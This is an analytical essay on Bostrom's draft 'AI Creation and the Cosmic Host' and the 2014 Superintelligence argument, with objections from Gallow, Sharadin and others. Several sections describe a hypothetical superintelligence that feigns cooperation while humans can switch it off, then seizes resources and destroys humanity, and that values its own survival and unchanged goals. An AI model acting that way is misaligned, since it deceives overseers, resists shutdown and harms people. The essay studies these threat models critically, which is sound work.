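# Nick Bostrom's "AI Creation and the Cosmic Host"

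## The paper and the 2014 argument it departs from

*AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (2024), by Nick Bostrom, is a draft philosophy paper about the creation of superintelligence, an intellect that far outperforms humans in virtually every domain of interest. Bostrom thinks that very powerful beings probably exist somewhere in reality as a whole, and he asks what humans, and any AI they build, might owe to them. He is a Swedish-born philosopher who directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford from 2005 until it closed in April 2024. Many readers know him for his book *Superintelligence* (2014), in which he argued that such a machine could easily destroy humanity while pursuing an unrelated goal.

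The draft is sixteen pages of nested bullet points under ten numbered headings. Three appendices discuss whether delaying superintelligence matters in itself, whether delay makes superintelligence less likely ever to arrive, and how it might affect the character of the result. The manuscript is version 0.5. Bostrom's *Curriculum Vitae* lists it as a working paper, and in August 2026 his home page still showed neither a journal nor a later version. Six of the ten headings contain "may" or "might". Two others, on respecting cosmic norms and on designing an AI that respects them, use "would" because they depend on such norms existing. Bostrom says in the last bullet of the main text that the exploration is "not an attempt to cover all possibly relevant factors and arguments" for an all-things-considered assessment.

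Bostrom argues that there is probably a cosmic host, an entity or set of entities whose preferences and agreements dominate at the largest scale of existence. The host may uphold cosmic norms, which are rules or cooperative patterns that hold among its members. If it does, humans have both moral and self-interested reasons to respect those norms and to make any superintelligence they build a good cosmic citizen, meaning one that respects the norms, cooperates, and does not press its own goals too hard. The host may even want humans to build such a superintelligence. Bostrom recommends humility, since caring only about the welfare of humans and other earthly beings, or insisting that human norms prevail at any cost, may be both objectionable and unwise.

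The thesis is mostly about what humans owe the host. How the host, or an AI that deferred to it, would treat humans is a separate question. Bostrom doesn't promise that they would spare humans, although human survival was the main worry in the 2014 argument.

### The argument of *Superintelligence*

Bostrom had set out the core of the book's reasoning two years earlier in a journal article, *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He begins by claiming that intelligence and final goals can vary independently, so that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. He calls the claim the orthogonality thesis, after the perpendicular axes of a graph. He allows some small exceptions. A very simple system may have no room for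 a very complicated goal, and an intelligent agent that urgently wants to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

Bostrom can accept that there are moral facts, and that they would motivate anyone who fully grasped them, and still deny that a sufficiently intelligent being would come to want what is good. An agent could be superb at planning, and no less powerful, while lacking whatever further faculty it takes to grasp those facts. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, of a man who cares about all his future pains except those that will fall on a Tuesday. The man may well be irrational, but he can still plan brilliantly. The gap between intelligence and moral motivation reappears in the 2024 draft, since a moral reason to respect cosmic norms will move only an agent that cares about moral reasons.

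Bostrom argues that we can predict some of what a superintelligence would want even if its final goal could be almost anything, because agents with very different final goals tend to want the same means. He calls this the instrumental convergence thesis. An agent that survives can keep working toward its goal, so it has a reason to survive even if it doesn't value its own life. It also has a reason to keep its goal unchanged, because it would stop working toward that goal if someone rewrote it. Self-improvement and better technology help with nearly any goal, and so do resources, because a mature technology could turn matter and energy to almost any use.

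The argument depends mainly on resource acquisition, and Bostrom argues that even a machine with modest goals would keep acquiring resources after it had met them. A superintelligence could harvest much of the reachable universe by building and launching a single self-replicating space probe, so even slight benefits would justify the effort. A machine that cared only about its home planet could still use distant matter to build fortifications or computers for planning. In a footnote, Bostrom imagines an AI that wants exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could check the count repeatedly. Each check would be worth less than the one before, but the AI would keep acquiring resources for checks as long as no other action had a higher expected value. A modest goal is therefore not enough to make an AI stop, and it would also need a reason to value restraint more than another check.

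The danger to humans appears when Bostrom adds a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that the first superintelligence could shape the future of life from Earth as it preferred. His example of a trivial goal is calculating the decimals of pi. The decimals never end, so the machine could always use more computers, which take matter and energy. While humans can still switch it off, its best route to more digits is to be useful and agreeable. Once it has a decisive advantage, humans are still a possible threat, because they might try to stop it or build a second superintelligence with other plans for the same matter. Their bodies and everything they need to live on are also matter it could use. When the machine expects more digits from destroying humanity than from continuing to cooperate, its behavior, as Bostrom puts it, "would instantly take a sinister turn", even though its goal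 has not changed. If Anyone Builds It's *Instrumental Convergence*, a later defense of the argument, stresses that such a machine need only be indifferent to humans and does not have to bear them malice.

Bostrom makes weaker claims for this argument than some of his readers do. In the book he calls it the outline of an argument for fearing that catastrophe is "a plausible default outcome", and he admits that it has loose ends.

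### Objections from Gallow and Sharadin

In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), Gallow separates two claims that Bostrom conflates. The first is that resources, technology and the rest would be valuable for a superintelligence to have, and the second is that it would be rational for a superintelligence to pursue them. Only the second can be used to predict how a machine will behave. A billion dollars would help most people with most of their aims, but trying to become a billionaire is sensible for few of them, because the attempt demands so much and usually fails.

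To test that claim, Gallow supposes that we know nothing about the machine's desires and models this ignorance by drawing them at random. A set of desires assigns a number to every way the world might turn out. The draw favors no world over another, is equally likely to produce a number a given distance above or below the average, and sets each world's number independently. On these assumptions, the machine is equally likely to prefer either of any two acts.

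Slight biases appear once there are three or more acts. The expected utility of an act is the average of the numbers for the worlds it might lead to, weighted by their probabilities. An average over many worlds tends to stay near the middle. When an act leads to one world for certain, nothing is averaged, so its expected utility varies more and it ranks first more often (and last more often too). If the numbers follow a normal distribution, the spread is proportional to the square root of the sum of the squared probabilities, which is 1 for a certain outcome and 1/2 for an even chance of four outcomes. So the machine leans toward acts that leave less to chance. Gallow also finds a bias toward keeping its present desires, as Bostrom predicted, and another toward acts that leave more choices open later, but none toward survival, self-improvement, technology or resources as such. In an illustration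 with three acts, the most likely act has a probability of about 38% and the least likely about 29%, which falls far short of making catastrophe the default outcome.

Southan, Ward and Semler dispute even the part that Gallow does not reject. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, they argue that rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals, because an agent that drops a goal does not thereby neglect the means to any goal it still has.

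In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* (2024), Sharadin starts instead from what it is to promote a goal. On a widely held view, an agent has an instrumental reason to do something only if doing it promotes one of the agent's goals, and the natural reading of "promotes" is "makes more likely". That reading needs a baseline for comparison. Philosophers have proposed several, and Sharadin finds counterexamples to each. On one proposal, an act promotes a goal if it gives the goal a better chance than doing nothing would. But some job applicants will get the job only if they do nothing. Doing nothing promotes their goal, yet it cannot give the goal a better chance than itself. Sharadin favors treating every such claim as a comparison between the act and a named alternative. The claim that seizing vast resources promotes almost any goal is then incomplete until someone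 names the alternative, and it may not hold against all of them. Sharadin grants that one odd goal that gave no reason to seize resources would not refute Bostrom, whose thesis concerns a wide range of goals and situations.

Gallow's result depends heavily on drawing the AI's desires at random. If every world's value is independent of every other's, then we can't infer how much the machine would like a world with a trillion and one paperclips from how much it likes a world with a trillion. Few goals that anyone would build or train into a machine have this property. Making paperclips, computing digits and earning money are all goals that rise with the amount of some product, and for such goals more matter and energy usually do mean more of what the agent wants. Gallow concedes that training may well make an AI's desires less than random, but sets the point aside because Bostrom's independence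 thesis seems to invite random sampling. Bostrom can reject random sampling, but he then needs some evidence about which goals real AIs will have, and Gallow is right that nobody can supply it by reasoning alone.

Sharadin's point seems to me easier to absorb, because a decision is already a comparison.

If the pi machine is a superintelligence with a decisive advantage, it serves its goal better by converting the planet than by leaving it to humans. The same may not be true of a machine with a small or urgent task. Gallow's example is a machine whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible, where hoarding resources would make the milk late. The 2014 argument therefore holds best as the conditional claim that an AI has reason to take what humans need if more resources let it achieve more of its goal and nobody is strong enough to stop it.

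### Distant powers in the earlier work

Whether anyone is strong enough to stop it depends on who else exists. Bostrom's picture of unlimited expansion assumes that the reachable universe contains no other intelligent life, and he warns in the book that an AI unsure whether other superintelligences exist faces strategic considerations "that we do not currently fully understand". A footnote to the 2012 article describes an AI that follows evidential decision theory, the view that an agent should choose the act that would be the best news about how things are. Such an AI might believe that similar agents exist elsewhere and that its own choices are evidence about theirs. It might then adopt a goal that is altruistic toward them, because doing so would be a sign that they had done the same. This is coordination without contact, in which agents that cannot affect each other choose based on what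 they expect the others to choose.

The book also briefly discusses an AI that behaves well because it thinks it may be in a simulation where good behavior brings rewards. Bostrom expects this possibility to have the most influence on an AI with a resource-satiable goal, meaning one that can be almost fully achieved with a limited share of resources.

In December 2014, Bostrom proposed a fallback plan for alignment, the task of making an AI's goals match what its makers or humanity want. Nobody knew how to write down a goal that might be safe, such as carrying out what humanity would want on fuller reflection, and the goals programmers could write down, such as computing pi, would not be safe. *Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification* (Bostrom, 2014) suggests giving the AI a goal that makes it follow the lead of other superintelligent AIs that may exist elsewhere in the multiverse,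 in the hope that some of them have values close to human ones. The plan is named after the long, hopeful pass that an American football team throws when time is running out.

In one version, the AI would work out what alien superintelligences would tell it to do if asked, and then do that. It would reason about this imagined exchange using its own model of the world, without anyone actually asking them. It would rely on the alien minds because they would be much better than human programmers at putting values into code.

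Value porosity is a newer mechanism for the same end. A porous value, like a sponge, is spread over a large volume but leaves most of it free for other uses. Suppose the AI wants every region of the universe the size of the observable part to contain at least one "cookie", an object that a superintelligence can make with almost no resources, such as a particular one-megabyte file. The AI can make a cookie in its own region but cannot reach the others, where alien AIs could easily make them. This allows a bargain in which the aliens make cookies and the local AI gives them some influence over what it does here, with each side acting on what it expects the other to do. If some of the aliens wish the local inhabitants well, they can use their influence to get the local AI to help them.

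Bostrom proposes mixing a little of this into whatever other goal the designers attempt. When the main goal has a value of zero or more, the formula is

U = U₁(1 + γU₂) + εU₂

Here U₁ measures success at the main goal, U₂ is a number between 0 and 1 such as the share of alien AIs that have built a cookie, and γ sets how much the cookies count. The tiny ε makes the AI value cookies even if U₁ is zero. If the designers fail and produce a paperclip maximizer with 10¹¹ galaxies within reach and γ at 0.1, Bostrom calculates that it would give up as many as 10⁹ galaxies to raise U₂ by one percentage point. If the aliens capture 1% of that surplus, 1% of them have any human-friendly values, and those values have 1% of the say among them, a thousand galaxies would still go to humans. His formula actually gives a tenth of this, because a rise of one point in U₂ adds 0.1% to the total, which is worth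 10⁸ galaxies and leaves humans with a hundred. His conclusion still holds, since human values can largely be satisfied with limited resources and a hundred galaxies is plenty.

The details are awkward. Other superintelligences must be able to guess what the cookie is, but human-level civilizations must not be able to, or the AI will end up trading with partners who have nothing to offer. If U₂ counts the share of all superintelligences that build cookies, an alien AI gains influence by copying itself, so Bostrom would count only those that arose independently. And if many civilizations want cookies of many kinds, the ones a given AI wants may get built anyway, which tempts it to give nothing in return. He suggests counting a cookie only if its maker built it to trade with this particular AI.

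He presents all this as a fallback in case nobody works out in time how to give an AI the goal humanity would really want. It would help only if bargains without contact tend toward cooperation and if some alien AIs have at least partly humane values. He offers no evidence for either, though he suspects that a good outcome may require the cooperation in any case. In most of the paper he treats deference to distant minds as a way of getting something for humans, but he also lists a contractarian reason for it, that other civilizations' AIs may have some claim to influence over ours, and that granting it might be "a nice thing to do for its own sake". Much of the 2024 draft is about this reason, which gets two sentences in the 2014 paper.

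## Whether a cosmic host exists and how it could have norms

Bostrom opens the 2024 draft by arguing that there is probably a cosmic host, meaning beings powerful enough to dominate the cosmos. The cosmos here includes everything that exists, even any other universes. The host's members might be galaxy-spanning civilizations, simulators, superintelligences or gods. Bostrom presumes that natural members have superintelligent AI, efficient space travel and enough computing power to run vast numbers of simulated histories, and that supernatural members can do the equivalent by other means.

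Bostrom thinks a cosmic host probably exists, because it could exist in several ways and any one of them would be enough. He doesn't give a numerical probability.

### Routes to a host

If our world is a computer simulation, at least one simulator exists. Bostrom relies here on his 2003 simulation argument, which concludes that at least one of three things is true: civilizations like ours almost always die out before they can simulate people like their ancestors in detail, civilizations that can run such simulations almost never run many, or we almost certainly live in one. The argument does not itself conclude that the third is true.

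The reasoning is mostly counting. Suppose that a fraction f of civilizations like ours reach the necessary technology, and that these run an average of N simulated histories, each with as many people as a real one. Simulated people then make up a share fN/(fN + 1) of everyone in the real and simulated histories. If one civilization in a hundred gets that far and runs a thousand histories, fN is 10 and the share is 10/11, about 91%. The share stays low only if fN is small, as it is under the first two possibilities. The argument also assumes that simulated people would have experiences like ours, and that we should regard ourselves as a random draw from the whole group. Bostrom has in the past put the chance that we live in a simulation at 20–30%, and more recently has declined to give a figure.

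A second route to a cosmic host requires only that the universe be very large. If the universe is flat or open (it does not curve back on itself like the surface of a ball), looks much the same everywhere and does not wrap around, then it is infinite. Anything with a fixed chance above zero of arising in a region then arises infinitely often, even if the chance is one in 10¹⁰⁰ for a region as large as the part we can observe. A finite but immense universe would probably contain advanced civilizations too. Bostrom is much less confident about the observable part alone, where he thinks other civilizations are "arguably not even likely". This second route seems to be the best supported, because our own existence shows that the chance of a technological civilization is above zero. But almost all of the other civilizations would be too far away for a signal ever to pass between us.

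Some physical theories suggest that other universes exist. Certain accounts of cosmic inflation, the rapid expansion of the very early universe, predict a vast or infinite number of them, and string theory seems to allow for a vast number of vacuum states that could each correspond to a universe. Bostrom is more careful about the many-worlds interpretation of quantum physics, on which every possible outcome of a quantum event happens in some branch of reality. He imagines a fair quantum coin toss that determines whether a simulator arises. If the simulator would run, for example, a thousand copies of our history, and only one outcome of the toss happens, the chance that we are in a simulation is about 50%. If both outcomes happen, each in branches with half the total weight, the simulated histories have a weight of 500 and the two original ones a combined weight of 1, so the chance is over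 99%. But the expected amount of simulation is the same in both cases, and Bostrom notes that someone who judges outcomes impersonally may have no reason to act differently.

The 50% figure holds only for people who reject the self-indication assumption, a disputed rule that your existence is evidence for a theory in proportion to how many observers the theory implies. Anyone who accepts the rule will consider a large, crowded cosmos more likely from the start.

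A powerful god would also fit the definition. Bostrom says only that some religious views support this route, so how much it supports the existence of a host depends on what the reader already believes. Cannon (2024), in *God the Cosmic Host, and AI Creation*, argues that the host is functionally God, whatever we call it. He is a religious transhumanist, and he reads Bostrom's account of a restrained host as matching the Mormon teaching that God gave up power over our world so that humans could exercise agency.

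The remaining possibility is that humans build superintelligences that come to dominate, which would be enough for the cosmos to contain a host. This makes the claim that a host exists easier to satisfy, but it does little for the rest of the argument. We can hardly look to a host we have yet to design for guidance on how to design it, unless we can predict what it will want.

Having several routes to a cosmic host makes it more likely that some host exists, but not that any particular kind does. A simulator could switch off our world, while a civilization beyond the observable universe can do nothing to us. An argument that requires a host able to reward or punish us directly therefore can't rely on the size of the universe to show that such a host is likely. The word "dominate" also raises a difficulty. If an infinite universe contains infinitely many powerful civilizations, each ruling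 its own region without affecting the others, it isn't obvious that anyone's preferences dominate the whole.

### Influence without control

Bostrom accepts that the host may not control our region, either because it can't intervene here or because it chooses not to. If intelligent life is sparse, perhaps none of the host's members can reach us. A simulator presumably could intervene anywhere, but might hold back if the purpose of the simulation requires it, and some theologians think that God holds back to leave room for free will. Bostrom's secular comparison is a couple who want their child to take over the family farm and could legally inject the child with a serum that would guarantee it. They might refuse out of respect for the child's autonomy, but still hope that the child chooses farming.

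The cosmic host may care what we do, either out of benevolence or for strategic reasons. For example, if one member of the host, B, treats another member, A, better when young civilizations behave well, then A has a reason to want us to behave well even if it doesn't care about us for our own sake.

A host can influence an agent out of its reach only if it controls something the agent cares about. The host predicts the agent's behavior, and provides what the agent wants in the host's own region only if the agent acts as the host would like. An agent that understands this arrangement has a reason to comply. The cookie bargain in Bostrom's 2014 Hail Mary paper has this structure. The arrangement gives the host no influence over agents that care only about their own surroundings, or over agents that have never thought about the host, a group that includes nearly all humans.

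The cosmic host may also exert control over humans later. An advanced civilization might arrive here, or humans might build a superintelligence that joins the host and brings humans within the host's reach. A simulator's reasons for not intervening might cease to apply. In some religions, God shapes a soul's fate more directly after death.

### From preferences to norms

A group of powerful beings can have preferences without having norms. Bostrom compares cosmic norms to the rules of a social club and the Geneva Conventions, and suggests that they may rest on an equilibrium, a pattern that each party has reason to maintain as long as the others do. He leaves open how much the members of the host cooperate. Many might work against each other or fail to coordinate. They might instead pursue unrelated aims without getting in each other's way, or they might cooperate closely or form a single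 agent, as a greatest possible being would by definition. Even enemies might favor a common norm. For example, two countries at war may both want an arbitrator strong enough to make them stop, although wanting one has no effect until the arbitrator has enough backing.

Members of the cosmic host might agree on norms because they have come to want the same things. Some thinkers hold that sufficiently enlightened individuals converge on one set of preferences. Societies with AI advisers and reliable ways to redesign themselves might also drift toward the same values. Bostrom thinks the lack of such convergence on Earth so far is only weak evidence against future convergence, because technology is about to change conditions so much. He also suggests that almost all alignment failures, in every civilization, might produce AIs misaligned in the same direction.

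All of this is compatible with Bostrom's older thesis that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. That thesis is about which goals agents could have, so their goals could still usually converge. But if the thesis is right, intelligence alone will not bring minds into agreement. Agreement would also have to depend on something in their histories, and Bostrom offers no evidence that anything there produces it.

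Members that meet could develop norms as humans do, by dealing with each other repeatedly. *What can we say about the cosmic host* (2026), an analysis posted on the forum LessWrong in March, raises the problem of distance. Light takes about 2.5 million years to reach us from the Andromeda galaxy, so a question and its answer would take about five million. Parties that far apart can hardly deal with each other repeatedly. They may also meet only at the edges of their territories, where neither can check what the other does deep inside, and norms are hard to maintain without such checks. The delays favor policies that each side settles in advance. They may also lead strong civilizations to prefer influence over conquest, if influence takes fewer resources, as empires on Earth have often found.

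The same analysis separates norms from domination. A norm lasts because several parties expect each other to comply, and because they enforce it or show restraint in return. A rule that holds only because a stronger party can easily impose it is domination. The hosts with the surest power over us are the least likely to share norms with us, because we cannot enforce anything against a simulator or offer it much restraint. Simulators could still have norms among themselves, including norms about how to treat the people they simulate, and that would satisfy Bostrom's definition. But a rule set by a lone simulator is just an order. We may have prudential reasons to obey it, though the moral reasons are weaker.

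### Coordination without contact

Members that will never meet can still model each other's choices, and whether this produces cooperation depends on how they make decisions.

Suppose two AIs in galaxies that cannot exchange signals can each do something the other wants. Helping sets the helper back 1 unit and benefits the other by 30. The first AI knows that the second reasons somewhat as it does, so it treats its own choice as weak evidence about the second's. It thinks the second AI is 55% likely to help if the first helps, and 50% likely if the first does not.

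An AI that follows evidential decision theory takes that evidence into account. If it helps, its expected payoff is 0.55 × 30 − 1 = 15.5. If it refuses, its expected payoff is 0.50 × 30 = 15. The extra five percentage points are worth 1.5, more than the 1 it loses by helping, so it should help.

Under causal decision theory, an agent chooses the act that causes the best expected result, and nothing the AI does can cause the other to help. If the other helps with probability p, helping yields 30p − 1 and refusing yields 30p, so refusing is better by 1 whatever the value of p.

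The evidential case for helping depends on the strength of the correlation. If helping raises the other's probability of helping only to 52%, the expected gain is 0.02 × 30 = 0.6, less than the 1 unit the AI gives up, so under both theories the AI should refuse. To break even, the probability must rise by 1/30, or about 3.3 percentage points. The correlation between very different minds might be too weak for that, which is why *What can we say about the cosmic host* treats this as the most speculative of the mechanisms. A large universe partly makes up for a weak correlation. If giving up 1 unit helps two distant parties, and each becomes 2 percentage points more likely to help in return, the expected gain is 1.2 and evidential decision theory once again favors helping.

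Causal decision theory can also recommend helping if the AI thinks it may be a simulation. A commenter on *Acausal normalcy*, an essay on this kind of coordination, points out that such beliefs affect what causal agents do. Suppose the AI thinks there is a 5% chance that it is a copy the other party is running to find out what the original would do, and it expects the other party to help only if the copy does. Its choice then has a 5% chance of causing the help, which is worth 1.5, provided that the copy cares about what the original receives.

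There is a little evidence on how current AI systems approach these choices. *ECL pilled models write constitutions for ASI* (2026), a companion to the LessWrong analysis, tested language models on problems where the two theories disagree. (ECL, or evidential cooperation in large worlds, is cooperation based on similarity.) The models answered once without special instructions and once with a long set of principles written for an AI that is 90% confident in a cosmic host. With the principles, Google's Gemini 3 Pro moved 29 percentage points toward evidential decision theory, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 moved 12 and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 moved 6, while one open model moved the other way. If a prompt can shift a model's decision theory this much, we shouldn't assume that all advanced minds share one.

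### Critch's case for shared norms

In *Acausal normalcy* (2023), the AI safety researcher Andrew Critch argues that many civilizations could arrive at shared norms without contact, and that these norms matter more than any single trade. He thinks researchers should study them rather than bargains between pairs of strangers, which look fragile.

In the usual story, civilization A simulates civilization B, which is simulating A, and so on without end. Critch replies that the parties can instead reason about each other, which takes less computation and need not go on forever. He cites a result in logic called Payor's Lemma. Let x be the statement "every party cooperates", and let the conditional be the statement "if x is provable, then x is true". Each party adopts the policy of cooperating if the conditional is provable. A six-step proof then shows that every party cooperates.

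1. If x is true, the conditional is true as well, because its second half is.
2. So if x is provable, the conditional is provable.
3. If the conditional is provable, every party cooperates, because that is their policy, and x is true.
4. Steps 2 and 3 together show that if x is provable, then x is true, which is the conditional.
5. The conditional is therefore provable.
6. By their policy, all the parties cooperate.

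In Critch's account, no civilization has simulated another. He adds that a civilization does better to work out what the whole population of civilizations would value than to look for individual partners, and that each civilization can influence what the population tolerates, for instance by refusing certain trades. Common norms become natural points of agreement, which makes them more common still. He thinks moral philosophers have been doing something roughly like this for a long time.

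Bostrom's main candidate for a shared norm is respect for boundaries, which means getting consent before crossing them. Cells have membranes, people have skin, families have fences and countries have borders, so very different kinds of beings could all think of the rule and expect others to think of it too. On a cosmic scale, the norm would mean that aliens should get our consent in some form before visiting Earth.

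A reviewer of the essay accepts that reasoning can replace simulation but doubts much of the rest. The reviewer thinks that human moral philosophy probably contains biases peculiar to humans, and that cosmic norms may depend on circumstances unknown to us. For example, most civilizations might hate logarithmic spirals, and we might be breaking a norm against them without knowing it. The reviewer also finds little mathematics behind the claim about boundaries and doubts that the logic extends far beyond toy problems, since searching for proofs is intractable in general. In the comments on *Acausal normalcy*, another reader suspects that most of the parties may be unaligned AIs that other civilizations built by accident, which would make their norms even harder to guess.

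The same reader asks why civilizations would settle on norms when they could merge their goals into one. Critch answers that merging is risky and needs its own rules. For example, the parties have to decide whether to add their utilities or multiply them. Adding favors a party that exaggerates its preferences, because one that inflates all its numbers a thousandfold will outweigh everyone else. Multiplying removes this advantage, since the factor of a thousand then applies equally to every option. It seems right, at least, that some agreement about boundaries has to come before the merger.

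But this answer doesn't explain why the parties would agree to respect boundaries in particular. Payor's Lemma works for any x, so it would equally lead them to avoid logarithmic spirals if they had all adopted the matching policy. The lemma shows that agreement without contact is possible in principle. To predict which agreement they would reach, Critch depends on boundaries being an obvious choice to every kind of mind, and so far he has only shown that this is plausible.

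### The ladder of assumptions and the silent civilizations

*What can we say about the cosmic host* lists five assumptions that the draft needs, each of which depends on the ones before it. The first is that rationality is a useful way to think about superintelligences and aliens. The second is that at least some of them can coordinate on a large scale, perhaps without contact. The third is that they have stable preferences about the cosmos as a whole. The fourth is that some of those preferences give us moral or prudential reasons, and the fifth is that a superintelligence could discover what those preferences are. Moderate confidence in each assumption leaves much less confidence in all five together. Someone who gave each one an 80% probability, assuming that the earlier ones held, would give all five a probability of 0.8⁵, or about 33%.

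The first step of the argument may be stronger than it looks. It requires little more than that beings who spread across galaxies are good at fitting means to ends, which they must be, whatever else their minds are like. They need not have human-style intelligence, which could be an accident of evolution. Octopuses, for example, are clever without building anything like our technology.

The assumption about preferences is weaker, because many advanced civilizations might not try to influence anyone. Some might stop expanding when they run short of energy or become too large to coordinate, and blend into their surroundings. Others might leave strangers alone on principle, or hide because they think contact between civilizations tends to end in war. The usual reply is that one expanding civilization is enough, and that even a peaceful one may contain splinter groups that launch their own probes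 once doing so becomes easy enough.

That reply supports the existence of a host, since Bostrom defines the host by its dominance and the expanders would dominate. It gives less support to the host's moral standing. If most mature civilizations are quiet, the host represents only a minority that happens to have taken the most space, though it might still be prudent for us to do as it prefers.

A civilization in hiding can also coordinate with others without contact, because this requires no signals. Indifference to what happens elsewhere would prevent such coordination, because the civilization would place no value on what others do far away. In the example of the two AIs, the 30 would be 0 for an indifferent AI, and no correlation could make helping worthwhile.

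## Why a superintelligence should follow cosmic norms, and whether it would

If cosmic norms exist, Bostrom thinks humans have both prudential and moral reasons to respect them. The prudential reason is that the host may treat us, or things we care about, better or worse depending on how we behave. The strength of this reason depends on how much power the host has over us. A moral reason could apply even if the host had no way to reward or punish anyone.

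Bostrom offers three moral reasons, which he calls derivative, epistemic and constitutive. They rest on different views of what morality is, so a reader needs to accept only one of them.

The derivative reason assumes the least. Under ordinary morality, people should defer or cooperate in some situations, and our place in the cosmos may be one of them. If several people share your sleeping compartment on a train and all ask to keep the window open, you may have a moral reason to leave it open even if you are strong enough to get your way. Bostrom thinks a guest who finds the house rules odd may also have a moral reason to follow them, as may a new immigrant who considers a law mildly harmful and could break it unnoticed.

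In these examples, though, you know what the other people want, and you have entered a place they share or own. The host has made no request that we know of, and humans have not moved into a place that belongs to it. The comparison better fits a future superintelligence that spreads into regions of space that others already have a claim to.

The epistemic reason is meant for people who think moral truths do not depend on what anyone wants or agrees to. The members of the host know far more than we do about nearly everything else, so they probably know more about morality too, and we should mostly defer to their opinions as far as we can guess them. Bostrom asks why our species, with its peculiar evolution and troubled history, would be the more reliable judge. The inference from general knowledge to moral knowledge is weaker, though, if Bostrom was right in 2012 that skill at planning need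 not bring a grasp of moral facts, because a host's technology would then be poor evidence of its moral insight.

Bostrom's constitutive reason is that cosmic norms, or an idealized version of them, are part of what morality is. The 2024 draft covers this in a sentence or two and relies on an earlier paper for the rest.

### Morality as nested norms

Bostrom (2022), in *Base Camp for Mt. Ethics*, starts with how people blame each other. They learn to predict what will make others angry with them, and groups settle on rules and punish those who break them. A society's moral norms are the rules that would describe its pattern of praise and blame if that pattern were slightly idealized. If your neighbors condemn you because they have made a plain factual mistake, you have not broken a moral norm, since they would stop once you pointed it out. The idealization has to be slight because it doesn't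 help you if your accusers would forgive you only after a million years of reflection.

Communities with their own norms sit inside larger ones, from families and professions to countries and perhaps humanity as a whole. Bostrom conjectures that the norms of the cosmic host form the highest level, which he calls higher morality. These norms may be much more idealized than ours, because the host is intelligent enough to carry out reflection that humans can only imagine, and its members may already live by the results.

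Higher norms can matter even to someone whom only the local community can punish. In Bostrom's example, a worker reports to a junior manager, who reports to a senior manager. The worker should keep track of what the senior manager wants because it affects how the junior manager will react. Even if nobody nearby is thinking about higher norms, a person accused of breaking a local rule can argue that the rule conflicts with one, but this will work only if the accusers need little persuading.

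In another example from the same paper, Bostrom imagines two communities, each with the norm that everybody ought to favor it exclusively. If the two are fairly separate, he says, members of one can treat the other's "ought" as a different concept that is of little concern to them. A civilization beyond our horizon is about as separate from us as a community could be, so we could take the same attitude to its norms. The constitutive reason therefore applies only if humans already belong to the host's community, as a town belongs to a country. Coordination without contact might create such a community, but it would hardly include humans yet.

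### Deferring to norms that nobody knows

One objection is that nobody can defer to norms they do not know. Bostrom replies that we can make some guesses about them. He thinks we should avoid harming local examples of things the host probably cares about, support cooperation that benefits everyone, and be modest and willing to learn. We should also secure resources and later place them under the control of cosmic norms, which he thinks may mean preventing existential catastrophe and building AI. The norms may be very abstract, but he suggests they could have a short version that anyone can understand, such as "Loving kindness".

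A guess about what the host wants can be worth acting on even if it is uncertain. Suppose we give up 1 unit of value to follow the guess, gain 10 if it is right, and lose 10 if the host wants the opposite. If the guess is right with probability q, the expected gain is 10q − 10(1 − q) − 1, which is positive when q is above 55%. So the objection succeeds only if our guesses are little better than chance.

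Some of these guesses about the host's preferences could plausibly be wrong. If most mature civilizations are quiet, they could dislike a rush to secure resources. The advice not to harm what the host cares about gives no direction until someone specifies what that is. The guesses about cooperation and modesty are safer, since it is hard to imagine a group of powerful beings with shared norms objecting to either. A sensible person might also recommend both without having heard of the host.

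Bostrom also considers having humans leave resources unused until the host can speak to us directly, or until we know nearly as much as it does. This depends on our descendants still wanting to follow cosmic norms, and greater knowledge might make them less willing. People who don't know what position they will occupy have selfish reasons to choose fair rules, and they may lose those reasons when they find out. The host may therefore care what we decide now. In the meantime, Bostrom suggests imagining how our moral disputes would look to an observer with no stake in them, or with a different evolutionary origin. This is good advice, but it amounts to careful impartial thinking by humans, and the host adds only a reason to do it.

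### The good cosmic citizen

A superintelligence could go further than humans in working out the norms, so Bostrom thinks we have reason to design it as a good cosmic citizen. He compares this to raising a child to be a good citizen of a country. Such a citizen contributes to the community but still has room to pursue their own preferences. Similarly, the norms may let a superintelligence use some of the resources it controls for its own purposes.

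A good cosmic citizen may also have a say in what the norms should be, but it doesn't get to decide how large a say. Bostrom lists several possible schemes, including one vote per person, per civilization or per joule of free energy, and extra votes for older or more powerful civilizations. Humans should not insist on the scheme that seems fairest to them regardless of what the rest of the cosmos has settled on. If members of the host are in conflict, a good citizen might try to help end it, as outside countries sometimes do by sending humanitarian aid or proposing a settlement. Bostrom warns that clumsy meddling can make things worse.

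He adds that the host may judge how we reached a decision as well as the decision itself, and that "Game theory may be morally suspect." He doesn't explain the remark, and it is in tension with his own argument, because the prudential reason is game-theoretic. An AI that cooperated only because it had calculated that cooperation was in its interest might behave correctly and still fall short of the host's standards. Bostrom makes a similar point about humans in *Base Camp*, where he says that morality may require us to have moral motives, in which case a person who obeys only out of fear of punishment is morally defective.

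### Whether a superintelligence would comply

Bostrom expects a superintelligence to recognize whatever reasons there are for respecting cosmic norms. Whether it acts on them depends on the kind of reason. Prudential reasons should move any superintelligence, because acting on them serves goals it already has, but moral reasons will move only one that has moral motivation. Psychopaths, as Bostrom describes them in *Base Camp*, may predict other people's moral reactions about as well as anyone else without sharing the motives. Similarly, the machine in his 2014 example, which wants only more digits of pi, could understand a moral claim perfectly and still not act on it.

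Even where the host has something to offer or withhold, the strength of an AI's prudential reason to follow cosmic norms depends on the AI's goal. Suppose an AI thinks there is a 5% chance that it lives in a simulation whose owner will shut it down, leaving it with nothing, if it takes more than a fifth of the available resources. If its success is proportional to its resources, it expects 95% of the maximum from taking everything and 20% from taking only a fifth, so it would hold back only if it put the chance of such a simulation above 80%. Suppose instead that its goal is resource-satiable, and that a fifth of the resources is enough to achieve 99% of the maximum. It then expects 99% from holding back and still 95% from taking everything, so any chance above 1% is enough to restrain it.

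Bostrom said something close to this in a 2025 interview with Adam Ford, that a hard, resource-hungry maximizer would be less likely to conform. The 2014 argument is a warning about this kind of machine. A host could still get it to conform by offering to increase what it maximizes somewhere else, as in the cookie bargain, but the offer would have to be much larger.

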